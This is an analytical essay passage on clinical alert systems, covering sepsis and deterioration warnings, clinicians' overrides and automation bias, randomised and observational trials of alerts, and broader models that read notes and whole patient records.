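The number of patients the team can help then becomes the limit. Case managers at Duke received a list of patients at high risk of readmission, but they could arrange help for only about a quarter of them. San Diego's figure of 1.65 warnings per nurse per month also depends on how many nurses share the work. If a hospital sent the same warnings to one central nurse, she would have many more to handle.

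### Filters that learn from past overrides

Developers have also trained models to predict which drug warnings a doctor will override, so that the software can hide them. A review of such methods, *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found that hospitals had adopted few of them, and that developers had tested them only on their own data or not at all.

These filters have the same problem as a sepsis model trained on billing codes. They are trained on what doctors did with each warning, but the hospital needs to know whether the warning was safe to hide. In Alabama, a filter that always predicted an override would be right 98.9% of the time, but it would hide every warning about anaphylaxis. If doctors override some warnings out of fatigue, the filter learns to hide similar warnings. Expert reviewers could provide better labels by judging a sample of warnings,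 but this takes time, and the range from 3.2% to over 90% suggests that they would first have to agree on a standard.

### Which false alarms come from missing context

The Alabama allergy warnings are an example of missing patient context. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug recorded as the allergen. The rest involved a related drug, often one with a low risk of causing the same reaction. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the software could safely hide 52% to 70% of the warnings by presuming that these patients tolerate the drug.

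The lower figure is safer to use because a patient who took a drug before the allergy entry may have reacted to it, which would explain the entry. The study also counted doses without checking whether they caused harm. But the missing fact was already in the hospital's structured records, so a simple rule could use this kind of context without a broad model.

Telling doctors that a patient has already received a drug might not change what they do. They overrode 98.9% of the allergy warnings about drugs the patient had already received and 98.8% of the others. Hiding every warning about a previously received drug would cut the number of allergy warnings from 101,492 to 30,135, but doctors would presumably still override nearly all of those left. It would also hide 718 of the 1,074 warnings that doctors accepted. Either the remaining warnings are mostly irrelevant for other reasons, or doctors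 dismiss allergy warnings out of habit. Doctors at the hospital overrode 81.3% of all pop-up warnings, so they do respond to some.

Other explanations appear only in free text or are never written down. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* classified responses to a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 warnings. The most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement (22.7% of all warnings), review the chart (15.1%) or talk to the patient (14.4%). In 98 typed comments, doctors also wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, or that another physician was responsible for the patient's blood pressure. A model that processes clinical notes might detect the intolerance, but it could identify the other physician's role only if somebody had recorded it.

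For sepsis, better context would help less than these examples suggest. Suppose half of Michigan's 163 false alarms per 1,000 patients concerned people whose infection doctors were already treating, or whose fast pulse had an explanation in the notes. If a filter removed all of these alarms without hiding a true case, the PPV would rise from 13% to 23%. Nurses would get half as many false alarms, but more than three in four warnings would still be false.

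The limit is easier to see with odds. The odds that a flagged patient has sepsis are

odds after a warning = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

At Michigan, the odds of sepsis are about 1 to 23 before a warning, and a warning multiplies them by 3.5 (0.60 / 0.17). For half of the warnings to be correct, a warning would have to multiply the odds by 23, so the additional facts would need to strengthen the evidence more than sixfold. The odds of sepsis within four hours of any single score are about 1 to 400, and a score above the threshold multiplies them by about six.

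Evidence strong enough to show which patients will develop sepsis may not exist hours before their organs begin to fail. Two patients can have the same infection, vital signs and medical history, and only one may develop sepsis. If both have a true risk of 13%, a warning about either will usually turn out to be false, even if the model estimated the risk correctly. Some warnings also count as false because a doctor treated the infection early enough to prevent organ failure, so the record contains no case of sepsis.

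## What clinicians add to an alert, and whether patients benefit

A sepsis alarm that is right one time in seven may still be useful if the clinician who receives it can tell which alarms are correct. This is the usual reply to the complaint that narrow tools lack context. It depends on clinicians having useful information the tool lacks and combining it well with the tool's advice. Experiments support the first condition much better than the second.

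### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested both assumptions together. They asked 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various findings. In some cases the radiologists had only the image, and in others they also had an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared these estimates with the judgement of a panel of experts.

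The patient history made the radiologists' readings more accurate. On average, the AI predictions did not improve accuracy, although the model alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions helped radiologists when the model's probability was close to 0 or 1, but made them less accurate when it was in the middle.

The team traced the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient's risk of pneumonia is 10% before the X-ray, and a white patch in the lung multiplies the odds by 4, raising the risk to 31%. If the model's prediction reflects only that patch, the risk should stay at 31%. A radiologist who counts the patch twice multiplies the odds by 16 and estimates the risk at 64%.

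Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital would do best to send each case either to a radiologist or to the software, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the software's prediction. The Swedish mammography trial similarly used a risk score to decide how many radiologists would read each image.

The experiment used old cases, so no patient depended on the answers, and doctors might do better after practice with one particular model. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a doctor who has the context will combine it with the model's output without help.

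### When the advice is wrong

If clinicians' knowledge protects patients from a tool's mistakes, it should do so best when the mistakes are crude. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause, sometimes with a model's advice.

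The researchers biased some of the models on purpose. One, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers also tested whether it helped to show which parts of the X-ray had led to the prediction.

| Advice | Diagnostic accuracy, compared with no advice (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
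| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. The clinicians had the relevant facts, since they got nearly three-quarters of the diagnoses right from the same material without advice. The explanations, which often pointed to irrelevant parts of the image, recovered only about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, a difference that chance could explain.

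Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite having reason to doubt it. Experience reduces this bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced and very experienced readers both graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced readers and 45% for very experienced ones.

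Both experiments probably overstate the danger in a hospital, where a doctor can go back and examine the patient and would soon stop trusting a tool that was often absurdly wrong. But distrust is also risky, because some of the alarms that doctors override by habit are correct.

### Which overrides help

For a yes-or-no decision, a clinician's overrides help on balance only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases she reverses. If the model is wrong 20% of the time overall, she has to find a group of cases in which it is wrong more than 50% of the time. A fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg easily meets this standard, but a vague feeling that the patient is different usually won't.

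The clearest evidence on overrides in real decisions comes from American courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had picked which recommendations to override at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm seemed to use relevant facts that it lacked, while the others overreacted to striking but uninformative details.

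*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This is consistent with the idea that people who know a task well can tell when to ignore advice about it.

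A hospital can't easily pick such people in advance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict which of 140 radiologists the software would help.

When alarms are for rare conditions, accuracy is a poor measure of both the model and the human response. A nurse who dismissed every warning would usually be right but would help nobody. A trial is needed to find out whether patients do better on wards that have the warnings.

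### Randomised trials of alerts

SCREEN, the largest trial of a sepsis warning, tested one of the simplest warnings in five Saudi hospitals. The alert was based on qSOFA, which is positive when a patient has two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. The protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped-wedge design. The alert first ran in all 45 wards without notifying staff, and every two months five more wards, in random order, began to receive it. Researchers could compare each ward with its own earlier results and with wards not yet receiving alerts. The bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge each alert, and the hospitals also trained ward staff in how to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

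*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in an emergency department in Cleveland. It randomised 598 patients to usual care, either alone or with a flag in the record and a notification to the department's pharmacist. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) randomised 6,030 patients in six hospitals. For half of the patients, a pop-up told prescribers that the patient had acute kidney injury. Two later trials tested machine-learning warnings of deterioration or death. CONCERN used nurses' records in 74 hospital units, and *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* tested a model that analysed electrocardiograms.

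| Basis of the warning | Who received it | Result with and without the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three simple signs (SCREEN) | Nurses and the medical team | Deaths in hospital within 90 days 15% lower (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%) |
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | Emergency physicians and pharmacists | Antibiotics after 2.3 and 3.0 hours; 24.1 and 22.5 of 28 days alive and out of hospital |
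| Rise in blood creatinine | Prescribers | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death in 21.3% and 20.9% |
| Nurses' record-keeping (CONCERN) | The care team | Deaths in hospital 0.55% and 0.95% |
| Electrocardiogram | Physicians | Deaths within 90 days 3.6% and 4.3% |

SCREEN is the best evidence that a sepsis warning can save lives, but there are reasons for caution. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, and data from wards with the alert came from later dates on average, so the analysis had to separate the alert's effect from the pandemic's. Sensible Medicine criticised the paper for emphasising the relative reduction in deaths over the absolute one. If four in every 100 patients died, a 15% reduction would save six lives per 1,000 patients. The main outcome also excluded deaths after patients left hospital. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports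 that staff ordered more lactate tests and intravenous fluids after an alert, which at least shows that the alerts changed care. But kidney dialysis became more common, as did infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that often causes illness after antibiotic treatment.

Earlier trials were too small to show whether sepsis warnings reduce deaths. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.18, so the warnings might have prevented many deaths or caused some. Patients in the warning groups received antibiotics only five minutes earlier on average. The review concludes that the evidence is insufficient to recommend screening and that guidelines should reconsider their recommendations.

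Its search ended in June 2024, six months before SCREEN's results appeared. SCREEN's estimate is almost the same as the pooled one but much more precise. The seven trials are therefore better read as inconclusive than as evidence that warnings fail. The five minutes are still hard to explain if warnings work mainly by speeding up antibiotics.

The Cleveland trial sped up antibiotics by about 40 minutes, using the same model that had ranked patients poorly at Michigan. The trial was small and ran in one department, and its finding that patients spent more days out of hospital needs to be replicated. But it shows that a poor model can help when a pharmacist is ready to act on its alerts.

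The kidney trial is the reverse case. The alert was almost perfectly accurate, because doctors define acute kidney injury largely by a rise in creatinine, which the software measured. But it made no difference overall. In the two non-teaching hospitals, which treated about one in eight of the patients, 15.6% of patients died with the alert, compared with 8.6% without it. That could be chance in a small subgroup, but the difference is large enough to justify testing even warnings that look harmless.

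### A nurse's worry, sent to the doctor

CONCERN uses the same kind of input that made version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model look better than it was. Its algorithm takes the pattern of nurses' entries in the record, such as how often they check vital signs and when they add comments. A nurse who makes an unscheduled check at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient.

Across roughly 60,000 admissions, patients in the units with the warnings had a 36% lower risk of death after adjustment. NEJM Journal Watch puts the absolute benefit at one death prevented for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by a quarter, possibly because doctors moved patients sooner.

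Version 1 often alerted doctors to what they already suspected. CONCERN's warnings reflected nurses' worry and also reached doctors, who might not have known of it. The same sort of information can be useless or valuable depending on who already has it. CONCERN was also narrow, with one output and a fixed set of inputs, but it carried patient context that no vital sign contained. Its effect is surprisingly large for an alert, and I would want a second trial before relying on its size.

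### How before-and-after results mislead

Most hospitals switch a warning on everywhere at once, so researchers can only compare patients from before and after the change. Deaths may already have been falling, or the later patients may have been less ill. Hospitals also tend to introduce a warning together with training, new procedures or a new record system.

Sepsis warnings pose a further problem because they can change who counts as a case. In an invented example, a hospital records 100 patients with sepsis in a year, and 20 of them die. After the warnings begin, doctors test more people and record 130 cases. The 30 additional patients are mildly ill, and one of them dies, bringing the total to 21 deaths. The death rate among recorded cases falls from 20% to 16%, a relative drop of 19%, even though the warnings saved no lives.

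Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, tried to avoid this by following everyone with a bacterial infection serious enough to cause sepsis, whether or not anyone had recorded sepsis. They compared four English hospital groups (Trusts). In the three that introduced a screening tool, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards. The researchers then adjusted for existing trends and differences between patients.

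| Trust | What changed | Adjusted odds ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening tool | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
| B | Digital alert, adapted locally | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| C | Digital alert supplied with the record system | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |
| D | New electronic record, no sepsis tool | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.61) |

Only Trust C kept a clear benefit. It used a standard alert, while Trust B's locally adapted one had no detectable effect, so adapting a rule to a hospital doesn't guarantee a better result. The abstract is more favourable than the table because it counts Trust A as a success based on an analysis that had not yet adjusted for the mix of patients. An earlier London study, which Honeyford and colleagues cite, had associated digital alerts with a 23% lower risk of death.

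The best-known results for machine-learning sepsis warnings are also observational. COMPOSER, the model used in San Diego, can return "indeterminate" for a patient unlike those it was trained on, which MYCIN could not do. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared deaths in two emergency departments in the five months after COMPOSER was introduced with a forecast based on the previous two years. Mortality among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast, a relative fall of 17%. The forecast accounts for existing trends better than a plain average would, but it can't rule out the effects of other changes made at the same time or a shift in who counted as a case.

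Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, followed 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, had flagged all of them before anyone gave antibiotics. Where a clinician confirmed the warning within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% in relative terms. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it could only compare quick responses with slow or absent ones. Clinicians may respond more slowly when a patient is hard to diagnose or the unit is overstretched, and either could raise the death rate. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but the record may not contain everything that delayed the response.

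### Patients just below the threshold

A regression discontinuity design avoids some of these problems by comparing patients just above and just below a warning threshold. A patient with a score of 64 is nearly as ill as one with a score of 66, so if the alarm sounds at 65, a sudden difference in what happens to the two groups probably comes from the alarm.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied it to the Epic Deterioration Index, which The Hospitalist identifies as the most widely used score of its kind, in four general medical units at one academic hospital. An alarm prompted a nurse and a physician to assess the patient together. At the alarm threshold, the share of patients who needed an emergency team, a move to intensive care or resuscitation was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alarm, according to HealthITAnalytics'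 *Clinical deterioration AI contributes to reduced care escalation risk*. The confidence interval ran from about 1 to 20 points, and the result applies only to patients near the threshold. Because calls to the emergency team counted as a bad outcome, some of the reduction may only reflect the nurse and physician handling problems themselves.

A much larger before-and-after study later evaluated the same score. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced automatic warnings. Here the warnings went to each hospital's rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to deteriorating patients on the wards. The share of high-risk stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. This increase was intended, whereas the academic hospital had counted such calls as a failure.

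The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for risk, so about a quarter of the apparent effect came from differences between the patients. Unrecorded differences may explain some of the rest. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, more cautiously describes an association, while the health system's announcement describes the warnings as contributing to fewer deaths.

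Comparing these patients with those who just missed the highest-risk category would help show whether the automatic warnings reduced deaths. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the category began at a score of 60 when the health system set up the tool. Suppose the death rate among patients whose score peaked in the high 50s had fallen from 12% to 10% over the same period. That is a relative fall of 17%, close to the 19% in the group with automatic warnings, so something other than the warnings would probably explain most of both falls. If the rate had stayed at 12%, the case for the warnings would be much stronger. The comparison is imperfect because staff trained to spot deterioration may also take better care of patients just below the cutoff.

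### Why accuracy and benefit come apart

The Epic Deterioration Index was one of the least accurate of the six early-warning scores that Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared over 362,926 encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. *Epic deterioration index falls short*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that its AUROC was 0.808, and simple scores that a nurse can add up by hand did slightly better. The index's outcome results are still among the more encouraging. The qSOFA screen in SCREEN is even cruder, while the kidney alert was nearly perfectly accurate but did not help patients.

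Part of the explanation is that a warning has to pass through several steps before it can save anyone:

deaths prevented = deaths expected × share flagged × share not already treated × share whose treatment changes × share whom the change saves

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients expected to die, the software flags 60. Doctors have not yet treated 12 of those 60, or 20%, which is roughly the proportion for version 1 at Michigan. If the alert changes treatment for half of the 12, and earlier treatment saves one in five of those patients, it prevents 1.2 deaths. Flagging 80 patients instead of 60 would raise that to 1.6, while keeping the same model but changing treatment for 90% of the untreated patients would raise it to 2.2.

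The same arithmetic makes the larger trial results look suspicious. If software flagged 60% of the patients and half of those were untreated, it could prevent 15% of deaths only if staff acted on every warning and earlier treatment saved half of the untreated patients. SCREEN's figure also covers every death on the wards, including those unrelated to sepsis. Either the true effect is towards the lower end of the confidence interval, or the programme helped in ways other than its warnings. The training may have made staff more attentive to all their patients, and low blood pressure and confusion are signs of many emergencies besides sepsis.

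Greater accuracy also matters less for most patients than comparisons of AUROC suggest. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Danish study of two million hospital encounters that compared a machine-learning model with NEWS, a simple score based on vital signs. The model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. Among patients whom NEWS already rated as high risk, the gain was 78.1 per 10,000. A better model is therefore most useful for sorting the patients who set off a simple alarm, for whom staff time is scarcest.

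### Who receives the warning, and what they can do

A rapid response team may help without any prediction model. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* describes a hospital that introduced one. Deaths then fell from 15.50 to 13.74 per 1,000 discharges, although the later patients were on average more seriously ill. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes a British hospital that automatically sent abnormal vital signs to such a team. Calls rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Both are before-and-after studies, with the weaknesses described above, but a similar gain with little or no modelling suggests that some of the benefit in New Jersey came from the team. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author of the New Jersey study,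 credited "the partnership around the algorithm".

A hospital system in northern California had nurses in a remote centre review every high score before anyone called the ward, so that bedside staff didn't have to sort out the false alarms. Researchers also reported fewer deaths under this programme than in a comparison group. Such arrangements cost money, and a small hospital with no critical-care team on duty at night can't copy them by installing the same software.

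The electrocardiogram warnings went only to physicians, much as the kidney alerts went to prescribers, yet deaths fell in the electrocardiogram trial, so the recipient isn't the whole explanation. The two alerts differed in what the doctor learned and could do about it. The creatinine result behind a kidney alert was already in the record, and acute kidney injury has no specific drug treatment, so the main response is to look for a cause and stop harmful medicines. The electrocardiogram model identified patients whose danger a doctor might not have recognised, and the doctor could then monitor them more closely or move them to intensive care. That trial involved only 39 physicians, and its confidence interval for the reduction in deaths ran from 1% to 30%.

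Missing context explains some of this pattern. CONCERN helped by passing one person's knowledge of the patient to another, and the experiments with radiologists show that knowing a patient's history improves diagnosis. But missing context can't explain why a warning based on three bedside signs appeared to save lives. It also wasn't the main obstacle with the kidney alert, where doctors had the whole record and the correct diagnosis and still did no better.

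None of the five trials randomised who received the alert. A hospital could do so by sending the same score, at the same threshold, to the bedside nurse on some wards and to a rapid response team on others. On a third group of wards, it could add a short summary of the patient's history to each alert. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the recipient, and the third would show whether context improves the response with the score and workflow unchanged.

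## What broader models add when they read notes and whole records

A model can be broad in two ways. It can use more inputs, such as doctors' notes or ten years of a patient's records. It can also have more general knowledge, learned from textbooks, other patients or other prediction tasks. The vaccination alert that missed patients without a spleen lacked an input, while MYCIN lacked general knowledge about cholera. Many studies of broad models change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

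### Notes for the uncertain cases

COMPOSER-LLM is the most direct test of whether notes improve a narrow model's warnings. It adds a language model to COMPOSER, the sepsis model whose introduction in San Diego was followed by fewer deaths. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in two emergency departments.

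COMPOSER uses only structured data to give each patient a sepsis risk score every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alarm, and a score below 0.5 does not. Between 0.5 and 0.75, most patients don't have sepsis and a higher score hardly raises the chance of it, so the software checks the patient's notes.

The language model is Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available model much less capable than today's best. It checks for about 50 signs, such as fever, confusion and fluid in the lungs. For each sign, the software retrieves the five best-matching passages from the notes, and the model answers yes or no with a short reason. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.

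Calculators then compare severe sepsis with 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure, a blood clot in the lung and alcohol withdrawal. For each condition D, they multiply how common it is by how often it causes each sign found in the notes:

score(D) = P(D) × P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × …

Suppose 20% of the uncertain patients have sepsis and 10% have heart failure, and a patient is breathless with fluid in the lungs. If 40% of patients with sepsis are breathless and 5% have fluid in their lungs, the score for sepsis is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.004. For heart failure, if the figures are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.063, so heart failure ranks far above sepsis. Two doctors listed the signs for each condition, and the team tuned the probabilities on one month of local records.

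The software issues an alarm if sepsis is among the five highest-ranked conditions and the language model also found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

| | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per 1,000 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 37 |
| Language model asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% | Not given |
| Calculator for sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 21 |
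| Calculators for all 19 conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% | 8.7 |

About one in six of these patients had sepsis. For every 1,000 patients, COMPOSER alone would correctly flag about 121 and wrongly flag about 415, while the full system would correctly flag 120 and wrongly flag 107. The team also ran the full system silently on 754 new patients in 2024. The results were similar, with a sensitivity of 70.8% and a positive predictive value of 58.2%, even though some notes were incomplete when the software used them.

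### How much the notes contributed

The PPV of 52.9% is probably too high because Shashikumar and colleagues counted correct and false alarms differently. An alarm for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alarm for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient without it, the system could raise an alarm that the evaluation would not count as false.

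The sepsis-only calculator doesn't rank conditions, so this problem shouldn't affect its PPV of 31.9%. That makes it more reliable evidence that notes help, although the gain over COMPOSER alone is much smaller.

The two figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much notes might help elsewhere. The calculators for all 19 conditions raised the odds that an alarm was correct by a factor of 3.8, and the sepsis-only calculator raised them by a factor of 1.6. At the University of Michigan, where version 2 of Epic's model had a PPV of 13%, the same improvements would raise it to 37% and 19%, respectively. Most alarms would still be false, but a nurse would check three to five patients to find one case of sepsis, instead of about eight.

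The language model did badly when the team asked it directly whether a patient had sepsis. It had the same notes, so the difference lay in how the system used them. The wording of the question may be part of the explanation. The team asked whether sepsis was present, while COMPOSER predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead, so "no" could be the right answer about a patient who was about to develop it. A more capable model might also do better. But in this experiment the useful general knowledge came mainly from the doctors' lists and the tuned probabilities, and the language model mainly turned notes into inputs.

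The notes may also contain what clinicians already suspect, as the orders used by version 1 of Epic's model did. Here the designers made suspected infection part of the alarm rule. They report that two doctors who co-wrote the study reviewed 50 false alarms and found a suspected bacterial infection in 31. This is weaker evidence of usefulness than it sounds, because the system had already checked for such a suspicion before sounding many of the alarms.

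There are two reasons to think the system did more than repeat the doctors' suspicions. It stopped making predictions once a patient had received antibiotics, so an alarm could still have sped up treatment. The notes also raised PPV from 55.4% to 80.1% among patients for whom doctors had ordered both blood cultures and antibiotics, all of whom the doctors suspected had an infection. The uneven counting of alarms may have inflated this gain as well.

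The sensitivity figures leave out some missed cases because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at least once. All 2,500 patients came from one health system. Nurses never saw the alarms, so the study can't show whether the alarms would have improved patients' outcomes.

### Patient histories as sequences of events

Other developers make their model broad from the start by training it on whole patient histories. They use the same method as for language models, with medical events in place of words.

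Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, has a high result on a heart test, and goes home with a new drug. Software turns this into a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. One token marks the start of an emergency visit, another the complaint, another the test, another the range in which the result fell, and so on. Further tokens represent the time between events. During training, the model predicts each token from those before it, and the software adjusts the weights to maximise

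Σ ln p(next token | all earlier tokens)

The event that came next adds −3.9 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 2%, and −1.6 if the model gave it 20%. Nobody has to choose a label in advance, since the label is whatever the record contains next. The model therefore also learns hospitals' habits of testing, coding and treating patients.

To estimate a risk, the software gives the model a patient's history and lets it generate possible futures, one token at a time. It then counts how many contain the event:

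risk = futures with the event / (futures with the event + futures that reach the end of the period without it)

If 6 of 60 simulated futures include a return to hospital within 30 days, 48 reach day 30 without one, and 6 run out of tokens before either happens, the estimate is 6/54, or 11%. This leaves out the 6 unfinished futures and assumes they resemble the rest, but futures with many medical events are the most likely to run out of tokens.

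Simulation works less well for rare events. With 60 simulated futures, a patient whose true risk is 1% has a 55% chance of getting an estimate of zero, and a patient whose true risk is 3% has a 16% chance. Many patients with different risks therefore get the same estimate. Chandak, Kondas and colleagues also object to the amount of computing simulation requires. In *EveryQuery*, they propose a model that uses a patient's history to directly estimate the risk of a given event within a given period.

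*Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns against treating the share of simulated futures that include an event as a patient's real risk of that event. If 60 of 100 futures include a readmission, that can be read as a 60% risk only if the model is well calibrated. "Zero-shot" predictions are ones the model wasn't specifically trained to make. The article recommends checking five things: accuracy on rare as well as common events, calibration, how often simulations fail to finish, reliance on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes, and accuracy in different patient populations.

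### Epic's models and their rivals

The largest published models of this kind come from Epic. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on records from Cosmos, a database to which 310 health systems contribute. The data covered 118 million adults and 115 billion events, including diagnoses, laboratory results, drug orders and procedures, but did not include notes. The team compared these models with others trained for one task each. The best of the single-task models were usually gradient-boosted trees, the method used in version 2 of Epic's sepsis model.

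| Prediction | Largest Epic model compared with the best task-specific model |
|---|---|
| Complications of type 2 diabetes | Higher AUROC on most tasks |
| Heart disease and stroke in patients treated for high cholesterol | Lower AUROC on every task |
| Complications of high blood pressure | Equal or higher AUROC on 6 of 10 tasks |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | Higher AUROC on 4 of 5 tasks |
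| First diagnosis of one of six diseases | Higher AUROC on 1 task, higher average PPV on all 6 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUROC 0.770, compared with 0.717 |

One model doing all this without special training is impressive, and it would save a hospital from building dozens of separate ones. But the comparison is not quite fair to the tree models, which received only a count of each token in the patient's history. A laboratory test and the range of its result are separate tokens, and all tests share the same ten range tokens. A tree could therefore learn that a patient had three very high results, but not whether they were for lactate or cholesterol. A hospital building its own tree model would normally include the lactate value itself.

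Waxler and colleagues also tried task-specific models that used the full sequence, and these generally did worse than the trees. But each was trained on at most 1.3 million examples, so the test doesn't show how well a task-specific model could do if it got as much effort as Epic's.

The task-specific models started from the same records, so the study mainly varied general knowledge, meaning patterns learned from millions of other patients and other outcomes. For Epic's next model, described in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) added children, vital signs, deaths and drug doses to the data and made the model four times as large. The AUROC for readmission rose from 0.772 for the previous model to 0.799. Errors in predicting laboratory values fell by 18% to 46%, but accuracy on new cases of asthma dropped slightly. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that they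 can't separate the effect of the new data from that of the larger model.

Outside Epic, the advantage of such models depends on the task. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) compares several of them with trees on records from Columbia University's medical centre. MOTOR, a model that learns to predict when events will happen, had an AUROC of 0.963 for death, compared with 0.875 for the trees, and 0.850 for length of stay, compared with 0.773. For stroke, the two performed about equally, at 0.869 and 0.872. On a set of Stanford records, *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) improved the prediction of long stays by three percentage points over the best earlier method, but did no better on readmission.

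General knowledge may help most with rare diseases, because a model trained for one such disease has few cases to learn from. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a model trained on whole histories predicted liver cancer with an AUROC of 0.931, while two kinds of gradient-boosted tree reached 0.656 and 0.743. For breast cancer, which is more common, the gap was only three to four points. However, the two tree methods work in much the same way but differed by 17 points on lung cancer. This suggests that at least one could have been tuned better, which would have narrowed some of the gaps.

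Broader models trained on past records also share two problems with narrow models. The outcomes in Epic's studies are mostly diagnosis codes, which omit conditions that doctors missed. The models also predict what happens to patients under usual care, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma. Nagarathnam and colleagues warn that forecasting what happens after a change of treatment does not estimate the treatment's effect.

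Waxler and colleagues also tested whether their model could pick out a patient's eventual diagnosis before doctors recorded it. For most of nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, it gave more than half of the patients at least a 10% risk of the right disease by the start of the visit at which they were diagnosed. But the researchers could not say whether the model had found the disease early or had picked up on tests doctors were already ordering.

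### Language models on structured records

Language models such as GPT have far more general medical knowledge than a model trained on event codes, and a hospital can give them a patient's structured data as text, but they have not yet shown that this is enough to predict what will happen. *EHRStruct* (2025) tested them on intensive-care records without further training. Gemini 2.5 was right at least 95% of the time on three tasks that only required handling the data. On tasks that also required medical knowledge, its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.62 and GPT-4.1's was 0.51 to 0.63, little better than chance. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

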